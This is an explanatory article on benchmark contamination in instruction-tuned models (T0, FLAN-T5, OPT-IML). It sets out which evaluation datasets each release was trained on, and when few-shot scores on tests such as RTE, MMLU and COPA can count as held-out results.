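# Benchmark leakage through multitask instruction tuning: when T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML can and cannot be used for held-out few-shot evaluation

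## Held-out few-shot evaluation and multitask instruction tuning

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They often use few-shot evaluation, in which the tester puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt, adds one unsolved question, and records whether the model answers it correctly. Accuracy over many such questions should show how well the model does a task it has barely any experience with.

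Multitask instruction tuning can make that interpretation wrong. Developers take a base model trained only to predict text and train it further on many labelled datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. T0 (from the BigScience research collaboration), FLAN-T5 (Google) and OPT-IML (Meta) are well-known models trained this way. Their developers used some of the same public datasets that other researchers use as tests, so a tester who gives one of these models five demonstrations may only be repeating five of several thousand examples from its training. Whether that happens depends on the model release and the test, because each family's developers held some datasets out of training.

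T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML date from 2021 and 2022, but the same question applies to the post-training data of current models, which developers use to tune a model after training it to predict text. *CausalMix* (2026) reports that the post-training mixture for the open model Tülu 3 includes FLAN v2, and *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 14,486 FLAN examples in a post-training set from another open model, Olmo 3.

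### Splits, demonstrations and the claim behind a few-shot score

Dataset makers usually divide their rows into a training split for fitting a model, a validation (or development) split for choosing between settings, and a test split for the final score. The running example here is RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), one of the eight tasks in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), a test of language understanding. Each RTE row has a premise, a hypothesis, and a label for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In one row, the premise reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, died of lung cancer at 44, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The hypothesis is true, but the premise doesn't imply it, so the correct label is "not entailment".

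RTE pools four rounds of a yearly competition, with text from news and Wikipedia. It has 2,500 training rows and 278 validation rows. The test questions are public, but their labels are not. Teams upload predictions to a server, which accepts at most two submissions a day and six a month to prevent tuning against the hidden labels. Because the hidden labels are awkward to use, many papers report accuracy on the validation split, so a "test item" in a published few-shot result is often a validation row whose label anyone can download.

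The vocabulary of few-shot evaluation comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. It contrasts fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, with few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts K demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompting uses a single demonstration, and zero-shot prompting uses an instruction with none. For each RTE question, Brown, Mann and colleagues sampled 32 demonstrations at random from the training split. GPT-3 scored 69.0%, compared with 71.7% for BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model fine-tuned on the training split, and 92.5% for the best fine-tuned model of the time. GPT-3's score is interesting only because it used just 32 demonstrations per question,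 since 69.0% would have been unremarkable for a model that needed all 2,500 training examples.

Models sometimes clearly learn a task from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation between the letters of words and had GPT-3 recover the originals, a task that web text is unlikely to contain. Accuracy rose from about 8% with an instruction alone to about 67% with 100 demonstrations.

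With ordinary datasets the case is less clear, partly because "few-shot" has two senses. Brown and colleagues use it for a procedure in which the model is given some demonstrations and its weights don't change. They state in a footnote that the term leaves open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, use it to mean that the model has seen only N examples of the task anywhere, including in training. A model given five demonstrations from a dataset in its own training mixture is few-shot in the first sense but far from it in the second. Only a model that is few-shot in the second sense can support the claim that it learned something from five examples, which is why the qualifier "held-out" is added. "Held-out" means kept out of training, and it is informative only when the writer specifies what was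 kept out: particular items, whole datasets, or whole task categories (groups of datasets that test the same kind of skill, such as natural language inference, which includes RTE).

### From a labelled row to training text

Instruction tuning starts with a template, a wording pattern that turns a dataset row into a prompt and a target answer. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper that introduced T0, illustrate the idea with an inference dataset. The input half of their template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and the target half maps each label to an answer word. Put the Reeve row through it and the prompt ends "is it also true that Christopher Reeve had an accident?", with the target "no". (They trained T0 on other categories and kept inference for testing.)

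One dataset row can produce many training examples because most datasets get several templates. T0's templates came from a pool of 2,073 covering 177 datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who introduced the first FLAN model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates per dataset by hand. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a movie review instead of classifying one.

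Developers then mix the datasets. Sanh and colleagues pooled and shuffled all their examples, and limited the weight of any dataset with more than 500,000. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset. Limits this high don't affect small datasets, so if RTE is in such a mixture, all 2,500 of its training examples can be included.

Finally, training adjusts the weights so that the target becomes likely given the prompt. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write the quantity to minimise as

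$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j})$$

where $s_i$ is the i-th prompt, $t_{ij}$ is the j-th token (word or word piece) of its target, $t_{i,<j}$ are the target tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current weights. Only answer tokens enter the sum. A web page that quotes an RTE premise without its label gives a model little help with the answer, and Li and Flanigan accordingly do not count a matching input as contamination unless the label comes with it. Instruction tuning supplies the label every time.

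Developers also have a good reason to train on every available public dataset, because training on more tasks tends to improve performance on new ones. *The Flan Collection* (2023) trained T5 models (Google's text-to-text models) of five sizes on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Performance on held-out tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and for all but the smallest model it was still rising at the largest number of tasks. But each dataset added to training can no longer serve as a held-out test for that model.

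### Scoring by likelihood, and the majority baseline

RTE has a fixed set of answers, and testers usually score such datasets by rank classification. Instead of letting the model write freely, they compute the probability it assigns to each allowed answer and take the most probable as its prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the list of options, such as "yes" and "no". Scoring details vary and can change the result. The log-probability of a long answer sums over more tokens, so it tends to be lower. Sanh and colleagues did not correct for this, for simplicity. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* mostly used the likelihood per token, but for three datasets it divided the option's probability given the prompt by its probability after a generic cue such as "Answer:".

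Wei and colleagues point out that rank classification can give the wrong answer when a model spreads its probability over different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on "yes", 0.25 on "no" and 0.20 on "not necessarily". It favours no overall, but rank classification records a yes. They addressed this by appending the list of permitted answers to the question. A model that has trained on the same answer words through templates already concentrates its probability on them, so part of the gain from instruction tuning on a rank-classified test probably comes from familiarity with the format.

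Any such accuracy needs to be compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of giving every question the most common label in the dataset. On the RTE test set, the baseline is 50.3%, and GPT-3's 69.0% is nearly 19 points higher. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the SuperGLUE task about which noun a pronoun refers to, the baseline is 65.1%, and the fine-tuned BERT model of Wang and colleagues scored slightly lower, at 64.3%.

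### Four kinds of exposure

A model can have met a test in several ways, and they damage different claims.

| Kind of exposure | With RTE as the test | What the RTE score can still support |
|---|---|---|
| Item overlap | The Reeve question is in the training data, word for word or reworded | Nothing about unseen questions, for the items affected |
| Dataset overlap | RTE's training rows are in the mixture, its validation and test rows are not | Ordinary supervised accuracy |
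| Source overlap | The mixture has a different dataset built on the same passages, for instance one for writing hypotheses | Depends on how much the shared text gives away |
| Task exposure | The mixture has other inference datasets but nothing from RTE | Transfer to a new dataset in a familiar category |

Benchmark leakage is the umbrella term for item, dataset and source overlap. Task exposure stands apart because it is often legitimate.

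Item overlap is the most obvious problem and is usually accidental. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists three ways it happens: a web page reprints a question, someone generates synthetic examples from a benchmark's problems, or a public dataset includes its test rows. Even careful teams still make this mistake. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's post-training data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The paper also found widespread semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but still teach a model to solve it.

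Dataset overlap involves no fault on the developer's part, since the training split exists for training. SuperGLUE's rules allow it, BERT's 71.7% depends on it, and accuracy on the untouched rows is a sound estimate of how well the model handles new RTE questions. Iyer and colleagues test this case, new examples from tasks in the training mixture, as one of three levels of generalisation and call it standard multi-task learning. The other two levels are new tasks from familiar categories and wholly held-out categories. But the result should be compared with BERT's 71.7%, where the model also had 2,500 rows, and not with GPT-3's 69.0%, where it had 32. This is true even if the prompt contains only five demonstrations, because the model has still trained on the 2,500 rows. Li and Flanigan likewise say that task training examples in a model's training data make an evaluation "no longer zero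 or few-shot".

If a product needs textual entailment and a model does it well on rows it hasn't seen, how the model learned the task hardly matters to someone choosing it. The model's entailment score becomes a problem when it is used as evidence about a new task that doesn't have 2,500 labelled rows, which is the situation few-shot evaluation imitates.

Source overlap is harder to spot because the names differ. WNLI, from the earlier GLUE suite, recasts the same kind of problem as the Winograd task above as inference. Because the two sit in different task categories, a developer could exclude one and train on the other. Not every shared source is a problem. Iyer and colleagues allowed pairs of datasets that both draw on a source as broad as Wikipedia, provided their labels were unrelated.

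Training on related datasets can still improve a model's performance substantially. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, before fine-tuning it on RTE, accuracy on RTE rose from 71.6% to 79.0% with no additional RTE examples. They reported both results, which is enough for an honest comparison. Claiming that a model can do inference without having been trained on it requires stricter controls. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the training mixture contained no datasets from its category. For inference tests, they also excluded paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each category they wanted to test.

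Published papers use different terms for these categories. Li and Flanigan's "test data contamination" corresponds to item overlap. Their "task contamination" covers dataset overlap, but it can also include what the table lists as task exposure, because they treat any example demonstrating the task as a sign of contamination.

### True few-shot learning

Labels can also influence a score through the tester's own choices, because few-shot accuracy is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, the order of the demonstrations and other settings. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of few-shot learning by the data used to choose these settings. In tuned few-shot learning, the researcher tries many settings on a large labelled validation set and keeps the best, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3 when they compared prompt phrasings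 and numbers of demonstrations. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher chooses the settings using other datasets. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples.

Let $A$ stand for everything chosen in advance (model, prompt, settings), $D_{train}$ for the small set of examples, $R$ for random factors such as their order, and $D_{val}$ for unseen questions. The aim is to choose an $A$ with low expected loss $E[L(A(D_{train}, R); D_{val})]$. True few-shot learning must estimate this loss from $D_{train}$ alone, for example by cross-validation, which predicts each example from the others and averages the losses. Tuned few-shot learning measures it on a large $D_{val}$. Perez and colleagues object that anyone with those extra labels could train on them, so the fair comparison is with a supervised model given the same total number of labels.

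Choosing prompts and training settings with held-out labels produced higher scores. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, they gave nine models five examples each and a choice of about a dozen prompts per question type. Prompts selected by cross-validation scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts selected on held-out labels, and only slightly above random picks. They also tested different ways of choosing two training settings for ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples. On RTE, it reached 76.7% with the settings that had the best validation accuracy, 68.7% with settings chosen by cross-validation, and 70.8% on average across settings. The cross-validation score varied widely between training samples (a standard deviation of 7 points), so the RTE gap alone is weak evidence. Averaged over all eight SuperGLUE tasks, ADAPET scored 77.2% with settings chosen by validation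 accuracy and 73.0% with settings chosen by cross-validation.

T0's evaluation meets this standard. Sanh and colleagues chose which version of the model to release by its accuracy on the validation splits of its training datasets, not on held-out tasks, and reported the median over all prompts. Wei and colleagues reported an average over templates, but their headline result, that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses the template with the best validation score for each dataset.

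Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision, including the validation rows. The same count applies to instruction tuning. If a model's tuning mixture includes RTE's training split, its prompt contains five demonstrations from that split, and the prompt wording was chosen on the validation split, then the "five-shot" result depends on 2,778 labelled RTE examples. If the paper then reports accuracy on the validation split, the tester has chosen the prompt using the same examples that determine the score.

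## Looking up what T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML were trained on

The quickest way to find out whether a model was trained on a test is to look for the test in the developers' lists of training datasets, which all three teams published. The lists show whether a test is "seen" (dataset overlap), "category seen" (task exposure only) or "held out" (the developers left out the whole category). Source overlap is possible in all three cases, and only a search of the text itself can find it.

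One model name often covers several releases with different training data, and the developers' summaries don't always match their own tables. Where a summary and a table conflict, the table's entry for the individual dataset is more reliable.

### T0, T0+ and T0++

For T0, Sanh and colleagues sorted 62 English datasets, including the test sets, into 12 task categories in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They kept four whole categories for testing: natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun refers to), word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word means the same thing in two sentences), and sentence completion. They held out the first three because most people can do them without any training, and sentence completion because it may be too similar to inference.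 They also excluded every dataset that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation, to make the comparison with GPT-3 fair. That left 39 training datasets.

The 39 datasets include four that are very common in few-shot classification research: IMDB (film reviews to label as positive or negative), AG News (news items to sort by topic), TREC (questions to sort by the kind of answer they ask for) and MRPC (pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases). T0+ and T0++ were also trained on all four. If someone gives any T0 model five IMDB reviews and reports its accuracy on the test split, they are measuring supervised accuracy, even though the prompt is few-shot.

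T0+ is the same model as T0 but trained on 49 datasets instead of 39, and T0++ is trained on 55. (Some papers and model repositories call them T0p and T0pp.) The ten datasets added for T0+ are the easy and challenge sets of ARC (school science questions), two RACE sets (reading comprehension from school exams), TriviaQA, WebQuestions, SQuAD v2, OpenBookQA, PIQA and HellaSwag. Sanh and colleagues describe T0+ as T0 plus GPT-3's evaluation datasets, but their dataset table does not mark ANLI (inference examples that annotators wrote to fool existing models), Winogrande (coreference) or StoryCloze (sentence completion) as training data, although the GPT-3 paper reported results on all three.

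T0++ then adds six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event), MultiRC, ReCoRD, WiC and the Winograd task. It leaves out RTE and CB, a small inference dataset with three labels. According to Sanh and colleagues, the only held-out tasks are then inference and BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual tasks. None of the three releases was trained on Winogrande or StoryCloze, but StoryCloze becomes "category seen" with T0+, which was trained on the sentence completion dataset HellaSwag, and Winogrande becomes "category seen" with T0++, which was trained on the Winograd task.

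Sanh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with 3 billion parameters and several versions with fewer prompts per dataset. These were trained on the same 39 datasets as the main T0, so the same answers apply.

How well the held-out categories isolate a skill is debatable. MRPC and two other paraphrase datasets are in T0's training data, whereas Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets when they tested the first FLAN on inference. Sanh and colleagues defend keeping them, arguing that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cite an earlier experiment where training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE lowered RTE accuracy. That is reasonable evidence that paraphrase training doesn't give away RTE's answers. But it is one person's reading and one transfer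 result, and a model trained on three paraphrase datasets has still been trained extensively to compare two sentences and answer yes or no. A tester who follows Wei and colleagues' rule wouldn't count inference as fully unseen for any T0 release.

Question answering causes a similar problem because it is so broad that some of its datasets may contain questions that really test inference or coreference. ReCoRD, for example, is classed as question answering, but answering any of its questions means identifying what an expression refers to. Sanh and colleagues kept ReCoRD out of T0's training data because it belongs to SuperGLUE, but they considered it impractical to inspect every other dataset for such questions.

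### FLAN-T5

FLAN-T5 is easier to look up because Google held out so little. *The Flan Collection*, by Longpre and colleagues, describes its training mixture, Flan 2022, and counts 1,836 tasks in it. The mixture combines Flan 2021, which Wei and colleagues built for the first FLAN, with the whole public pool of prompts that T0's templates came from. It also includes most of the collection described in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), for which 88 people contributed 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. The rest is datasets for step-by-step reasoning, dialogue and programming. Google trained both FLAN-T5 and the much larger Flan-PaLM on Flan 2022.

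Longpre and colleagues also counted how much of each earlier collection is in Flan 2022. For Flan 2021 it is 62 of 62 tasks, and for the T0 collection it is also 62 of 62. Because the 62 in T0's case include the test sets, FLAN-T5 has trained on RTE, CB and ANLI, which BigScience kept out of every T0 release. It has also trained on Winogrande, StoryCloze, COPA, BoolQ and ARC, as well as IMDB, AG News, TREC and MRPC. Some of this is easy to confirm: the list of Flan 2021's 70 tasks posted by aslawliet, in *flan2021-full*, a dataset page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, opens with AG News, both ARC sets, the three rounds of ANLI and BoolQ. (Task counts for the same collection differ between sources because each team defines a task differently.)

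A task held out for one model may not be held out for the next, because developers who reuse the data usually train on all of it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues set aside 154 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks in 12 categories for testing. When training Tk-Instruct, they also dropped any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. Flan 2022, the collection used to train FLAN-T5, includes 1,556 of the 1,613 tasks that Longpre and colleagues count in Super-NaturalInstructions. Even if every missing task were a test task, FLAN-T5's training data would still include more than 90 of the 154. A few-shot score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test set can therefore support a held-out claim for Tk-Instruct but not for FLAN-T5.

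Longpre and colleagues evaluate FLAN-T5 on a "Held-In" group of eight tasks that are in its training collection: RTE, the three rounds of ANLI, BoolQ, the two ARC sets and a set of middle-school science exams. They report accuracy on the validation splits and present it as performance on tasks the model was trained on. A later paper that uses FLAN-T5's RTE score as evidence of few-shot learning makes a claim that FLAN-T5's developers didn't make.

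The declared held-out tests are MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects including law and medicine, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM did worse than human raters. Contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions had turned MMLU exams into tasks of their own, so Longpre and colleagues removed those tasks at training time in addition to leaving out the MMLU dataset.

Removing MMLU from the training data holds out the dataset but not its category. FLAN-T5 trained on ARC, OpenBookQA, RACE and several other multiple-choice datasets, many of them from school exams. Iyer and colleagues, whose pool of training data was very similar, classified MMLU as a new dataset in a seen category, which is the better label for few-shot evaluation. FLAN-T5's MMLU score shows how well it handles new exam subjects, but the model had already trained on multiple-choice exam questions before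 it saw five MMLU demonstrations.

It is less clear whether tasks adapted from BIG-bench remain in FLAN-T5's training data. Longpre and colleagues mention removing only MMLU tasks, and the counts fit that, since 1,613 minus 1,556 is 57, the number of MMLU subjects. So any task that a contributor took from BIG-bench probably stayed in. Wang, Mishra and colleagues write that BIG-bench has "little overlap" with their collection, which suggests that there are few such tasks, though there may still be some. Contributors also wrote synthetic tasks, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers, that resemble some of the list and counting puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard without copying them.

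StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, is one of the BIG-bench tasks T0's developers tested on. It is also one of the reasoning datasets in Flan 2022, so FLAN-T5 has seen at least one BIG-bench task, and the full BIG-bench collection is not held out for it. StrategyQA isn't among the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. It is reasonable to treat those 23 provisionally as held out, but someone who needs certainty would need to compare each of them with the public list of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

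Longpre and colleagues name five more datasets as outside the Flan 2022 mixture. They used these datasets to test how well FLAN-T5 adapts to a new task with further training. Two of them, WANLI and MedNLI (medical notes), can be used to test FLAN-T5 on inference with a dataset that its developers say it hasn't trained on, though only at the "category seen" level.

### OPT-IML and its three levels of testing

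For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues pooled eight collections:

| Collection | Tasks | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | Tasks with long written definitions |
| PromptSource | 280 | The prompt pool behind T0 |
| CrossFit | 159 | Datasets for research on transfer between tasks |
| FLAN | 70 | The mixture for the first FLAN |
| T5 | 36 | Datasets used with Google's T5 |
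| UnifiedSKG | 21 | Questions about tables and databases |
| ExMix | 14 | Further supervised datasets |
| Reasoning | 14 | Answers with step-by-step explanations |

The collections merged for OPT-IML contain 2,207 tasks in total, but many popular datasets appear in several collections, so the merged pool has 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. Iyer and colleagues used 1,545 of these for training, 35 for choosing settings and 87 for the final tests.

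Unlike the developers of T0 and FLAN-T5, OPT-IML's developers planned three levels of testing from the start. Iyer and colleagues call these fully held-out, partially supervised and fully supervised, which correspond to "held out", "category seen" and "seen". Inference, coreference and cause-and-effect tasks such as COPA are fully held-out. BoolQ, ARC, RACE and MMLU are partially supervised, and SQuAD v1 (questions about Wikipedia passages) is fully supervised. To protect the first two levels, Iyer and colleagues also searched for word sequences shared between training and test tasks and removed one side of any pair where training could give an unfair advantage.

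The T0 and FLAN collections contain some templates that reverse a dataset's task, so that one question-answering dataset also trains question generation. Iyer and colleagues also dropped these templates, to keep each dataset in one category. T0 and FLAN-T5 trained on them, so a dataset's category in the T0 and FLAN-T5 tables doesn't cover every task the models learned from it.

The first level is less secure than it looks. A results table in the paper compares OPT-IML with T0 on 12 tests, and its caption describes all of them as held out for both models. But one of the 12, a dialogue dataset called Blended Skill Talk, appears elsewhere in the paper as fully supervised. Iyer and colleagues also note in the text that two others, which test for social bias, aren't from held-out categories. Anyone copying results from the table should check each test separately.

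OPT-IML may have trained on inference, although the paper declares it held out. Iyer and colleagues gave 1% of the training mixture to a collection of 14 reasoning datasets, one of which is e-SNLI. It adds written explanations to the labels of SNLI, a large inference dataset that is one of OPT-IML's held-out tests. If e-SNLI was in the final mixture, OPT-IML trained on SNLI's own sentence pairs. The search for shared word sequences should have caught this, since the sentences are identical, but the paper lists all 14 datasets without saying which, if any, the search removed. WinoWhy, in the same collection, raises the same question for coreference because it adds reasons to Winograd questions. Inference is probably held out as declared, but a careful tester would look for e-SNLI in the training files before relying on that.

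### What changes in OPT-IML-Max

All of this applies to the version called simply OPT-IML, which trained on about 1,500 tasks, with some kept for evaluation, according to its model card on Hugging Face. Iyer and colleagues also trained OPT-IML-Max on the whole pool of 1,991 tasks. Its training data therefore includes RTE, CB, ANLI, COPA, BoolQ and ARC, which were held out from standard OPT-IML at one level or another.

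OPT-IML Max has 446 more training tasks than standard OPT-IML. Of these, 122 are the tasks reserved for choosing settings and for testing. Some of the other 324 are probably tasks that Iyer and colleagues had removed because they overlapped with a test. If so, Max trained on these overlapping tasks as well as on the tests themselves.

Iyer and colleagues built Max to compete with FLAN-T5 on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and RAFT, a set of practical text classification tasks, and they report its scores only on those three. Max might have been trained on MMLU. The collection that Iyer and colleagues started from included the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks made from MMLU exams, which Longpre and colleagues removed for FLAN-T5, and they don't describe removing them for Max. They label MMLU a new dataset in a seen category, but that label comes from their experiments with the standard training split and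 might not apply to Max.

### How much of their training data FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML share

Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks (2,067 of 2,207) are also in Flan 2022, and that nearly all Flan 2022 tasks appear in OPT-IML in some form. They wanted to explain why the 3- and 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 models beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They argue that a greater variety of tasks can't be the main reason, because the two collections share so much training data. They suspect the cause is differences in the templates and in how the two teams mixed prompts with and without demonstrations.

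The 94% is an imperfect guide to what a model has seen. It uses Iyer and colleagues' count before they merged duplicates, so a dataset that appears in four collections counts four times. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 73% of the 2,207 tasks, so the percentage mostly reflects how much of that collection Google kept. The denominator is also everything that Iyer and colleagues gathered, which is a fair description of Max but not of standard OPT-IML. Standard OPT-IML and FLAN-T5 differ most on the tests that Iyer and colleagues held out, which are the ones that matter for a few-shot evaluation.

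Of the roughly 140 tasks that aren't shared, 57 are in Super-NaturalInstructions and 44 are in CrossFit, according to Longpre and colleagues' counts for the separate collections. The 57 are the largest known difference between the two pools, and they are presumably the MMLU tasks, which Google removed to keep MMLU as a held-out test.

FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML didn't train equally on the datasets they share. Flan 2021 and some added dialogue and programming data make up 46% of FLAN-T5's mixture, while Flan 2021 makes up 20% of OPT-IML's. The T0 prompt pool makes up 28% of FLAN-T5's mixture and 45% of OPT-IML's, and Super-NaturalInstructions makes up 25% of both. "Seen" therefore means only that a dataset was in the mixture, regardless of how often the model trained on each row.

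### The lookup table

The table shows which of nine common tests each of six releases was trained on. It relies on the developers' lists. Where developers disagree about categories, it uses the categories of the team that trained the model.

| Test | T0 | T0+ | T0++ | FLAN-T5 | OPT-IML | OPT-IML-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | held out | held out | held out | seen | held out* | seen |
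| CB | held out | held out | held out | seen | held out* | seen |
| ANLI | held out | held out | held out | seen | held out* | seen |
| BoolQ | category seen | category seen | seen | seen | category seen | seen |
| COPA | held out | category seen | seen | seen | held out | seen |
| ARC | category seen | seen | seen | seen | category seen | seen |
| SST-2 | category seen | category seen | category seen | seen | seen | seen |
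| MMLU | category seen | category seen | category seen | category seen | category seen | category seen, perhaps seen |
| BIG-Bench Hard | held out | held out | held out | held out | held out | held out |

\* Unless e-SNLI stayed in the reasoning data.

Whether COPA counts as held out for T0+ depends on how tasks are categorized. Sanh and colleagues put COPA under sentence completion with HellaSwag, which T0+ was trained on. Iyer and colleagues put it under cause and effect, so by their categories COPA might still be held out despite the training on HellaSwag. The choice of category makes no difference for ARC. Sanh and colleagues list it under closed-book question answering in their table and under multiple-choice questions in their text, but T0 was trained on other datasets of both kinds.

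Whether the models were trained on SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, has to be partly inferred. None of the T0 lists include it, but they do include five other sentiment datasets. Flan 2021, which FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML both incorporated, includes SST-2 in a group with IMDB, Yelp and Sentiment140. Iyer and colleagues use sentiment analysis as their example of a category that fully overlaps with training, so "seen" is very likely right for standard OPT-IML as well. For T0, "category seen" understates the overlap, because one of its five sentiment datasets, Rotten Tomatoes, draws on the same review sentences as SST-2, which a comparison of dataset names misses.

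BIG-Bench Hard is a bundle of 23 quite different tasks rather than a single category, so "held out" in its row means only that no team reports training on it as a benchmark. For T0, the declaration covers all of BIG-bench, and Sanh and colleagues consider a large overlap unlikely because BIG-bench is meant to test new skills. The doubt about Super-NaturalInstructions applies to FLAN-T5 and both versions of OPT-IML. Some of the 23 tasks also resemble familiar categories. For example, one asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, which is a coreference task.

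Each task in a suite like SuperGLUE needs its own lookup. T0++ trained on six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and the other two are held out, so its average over the suite mixes supervised accuracy with transfer to a new task category. The original T0 is otherwise the same model but trained on none of the eight. If a paper reports only the average, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from tasks the model trained on.

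### RTE from one release to the next

Suppose a tester puts five demonstrations from RTE's training split before each question in its validation split. The tester runs the same prompts through T0++, FLAN-T5, OPT-IML and OPT-IML-Max, and lists the four scores side by side in a table headed "5-shot".

The sharpest contrast is between T0++ and the largest FLAN-T5, which both have 11 billion parameters and both start from a T5 model that Google had trained further on ordinary text prediction. T0++ was trained on 55 datasets, none of which Sanh and colleagues categorize as natural language inference. The five demonstrations are therefore the first labelled RTE rows it has received from its developers or the tester, and by those categories its first labelled inference examples of any kind. Its score can support a claim about a new task, with the reservation about paraphrase datasets. FLAN-T5's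 training mixture included RTE's 2,500 training rows, along with CB, ANLI and other inference datasets, so its score is ordinary supervised accuracy.

The contrast between the two versions of OPT-IML is just as large and easier to miss. Standard OPT-IML was not trained on RTE or, if e-SNLI was removed, on anything else from the category. OPT-IML-Max was trained on RTE from several collections, including FLAN and the T0 prompt pool. Iyer and colleagues tested standard OPT-IML on both of those versions of RTE. The two models come in the same sizes and start from the same base model, so "OPT-IML 30B" in a results table could mean either one, but RTE was held out only from the standard version.

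"FLAN" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean FLAN-T5 or the first FLAN, which has 137 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues measured the first FLAN's RTE score on a separate model tuned without RTE's task category, so that score is held-out. FLAN-T5's RTE score is not, because its training mixture contains all of the first FLAN's training data, including RTE.

So in the tester's table, the scores of T0++ and standard OPT-IML are comparable with GPT-3's few-shot result, allowing for the training on other tasks, while those of FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML-Max should be compared with BERT's. If FLAN-T5 scores higher than T0++, that doesn't show that it learns better from demonstrations, because the two models had very different amounts of RTE training before they were given any demonstrations.

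## Finding overlap that dataset names do not show

A developer's list of training datasets can be accurate and still hide overlap with a test. Dataset makers reuse each other's material: WNLI uses Winograd puzzles, and e-SNLI uses SNLI. Reversed templates also give a dataset a different task, and two datasets with different names and tasks can draw on the same news articles.

Finding these overlaps requires comparing the text itself. If the developers have released the training data, the usual method is an n-gram search, which looks for shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A 13-gram search flags a test question if any 13 in a row also occur in the training data, because unrelated texts rarely share a run that long by chance. If the developers have not released the data, a tester can only study how the model behaves, which usually gives weaker evidence.

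### One COPA question in four formats

An n-gram search finds overlap only if the text stays intact when it is converted into a prompt, and short questions often don't. Iyer and colleagues show one COPA question as it appears in four of the collections they merged for OPT-IML. The premise is "The terrorist set off the bomb", and the model has to choose the likelier effect, "The bomb exploded" or "The bomb was deactivated". Each collection puts different text around those three phrases.

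| Collection | Between premise and options | Option markers | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | nothing (a long task definition comes before the premise) | (1) and (2) | 1 |
| PromptSource | "so" | dashes | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | "What is the effect?" and "OPTIONS:" | dashes | The bomb exploded. |
| CrossFit | nothing | (A) and (B) | The bomb exploded. |

No two formats share a 13-word run, because the whole question has only 13 words and every template breaks them up. If the search treats each option marker as a break, the longest run that any two versions share is the six-word premise. If it ignores the dashes, the PromptSource and FLAN versions share a seven-word run containing both options, or a ten-word run if the search includes the target answer. Iyer and colleagues put a randomly chosen cue such as "Answer:" before the target, so the run reaches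 11 words when both versions get the same cue.

A search that also deleted the labels (1), (2), (A) and (B) would find that the Super-NaturalInstructions and CrossFit versions share a run of exactly 13 words. It would still miss the PromptSource and FLAN versions, because their templates insert words after the premise. These counts are in words. Counting punctuation marks and word pieces separately gives longer runs, so two searches with n = 13 can give different results.

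Longer questions are much easier to find. The RTE premise about Dana Reeve is one sentence of more than 20 words, so a template that includes it whole keeps many 13-word runs intact. A 13-gram search therefore suits RTE and BoolQ, which have long passages. It is unreliable for COPA, and it can't find the shortest SST-2 reviews unless the template around them also matches. One review that Li and Flanigan use as an example, which calls a film "a charming and often affecting journey", is only seven words long. For tests like these, looking up dataset names is the better method, despite its gaps.

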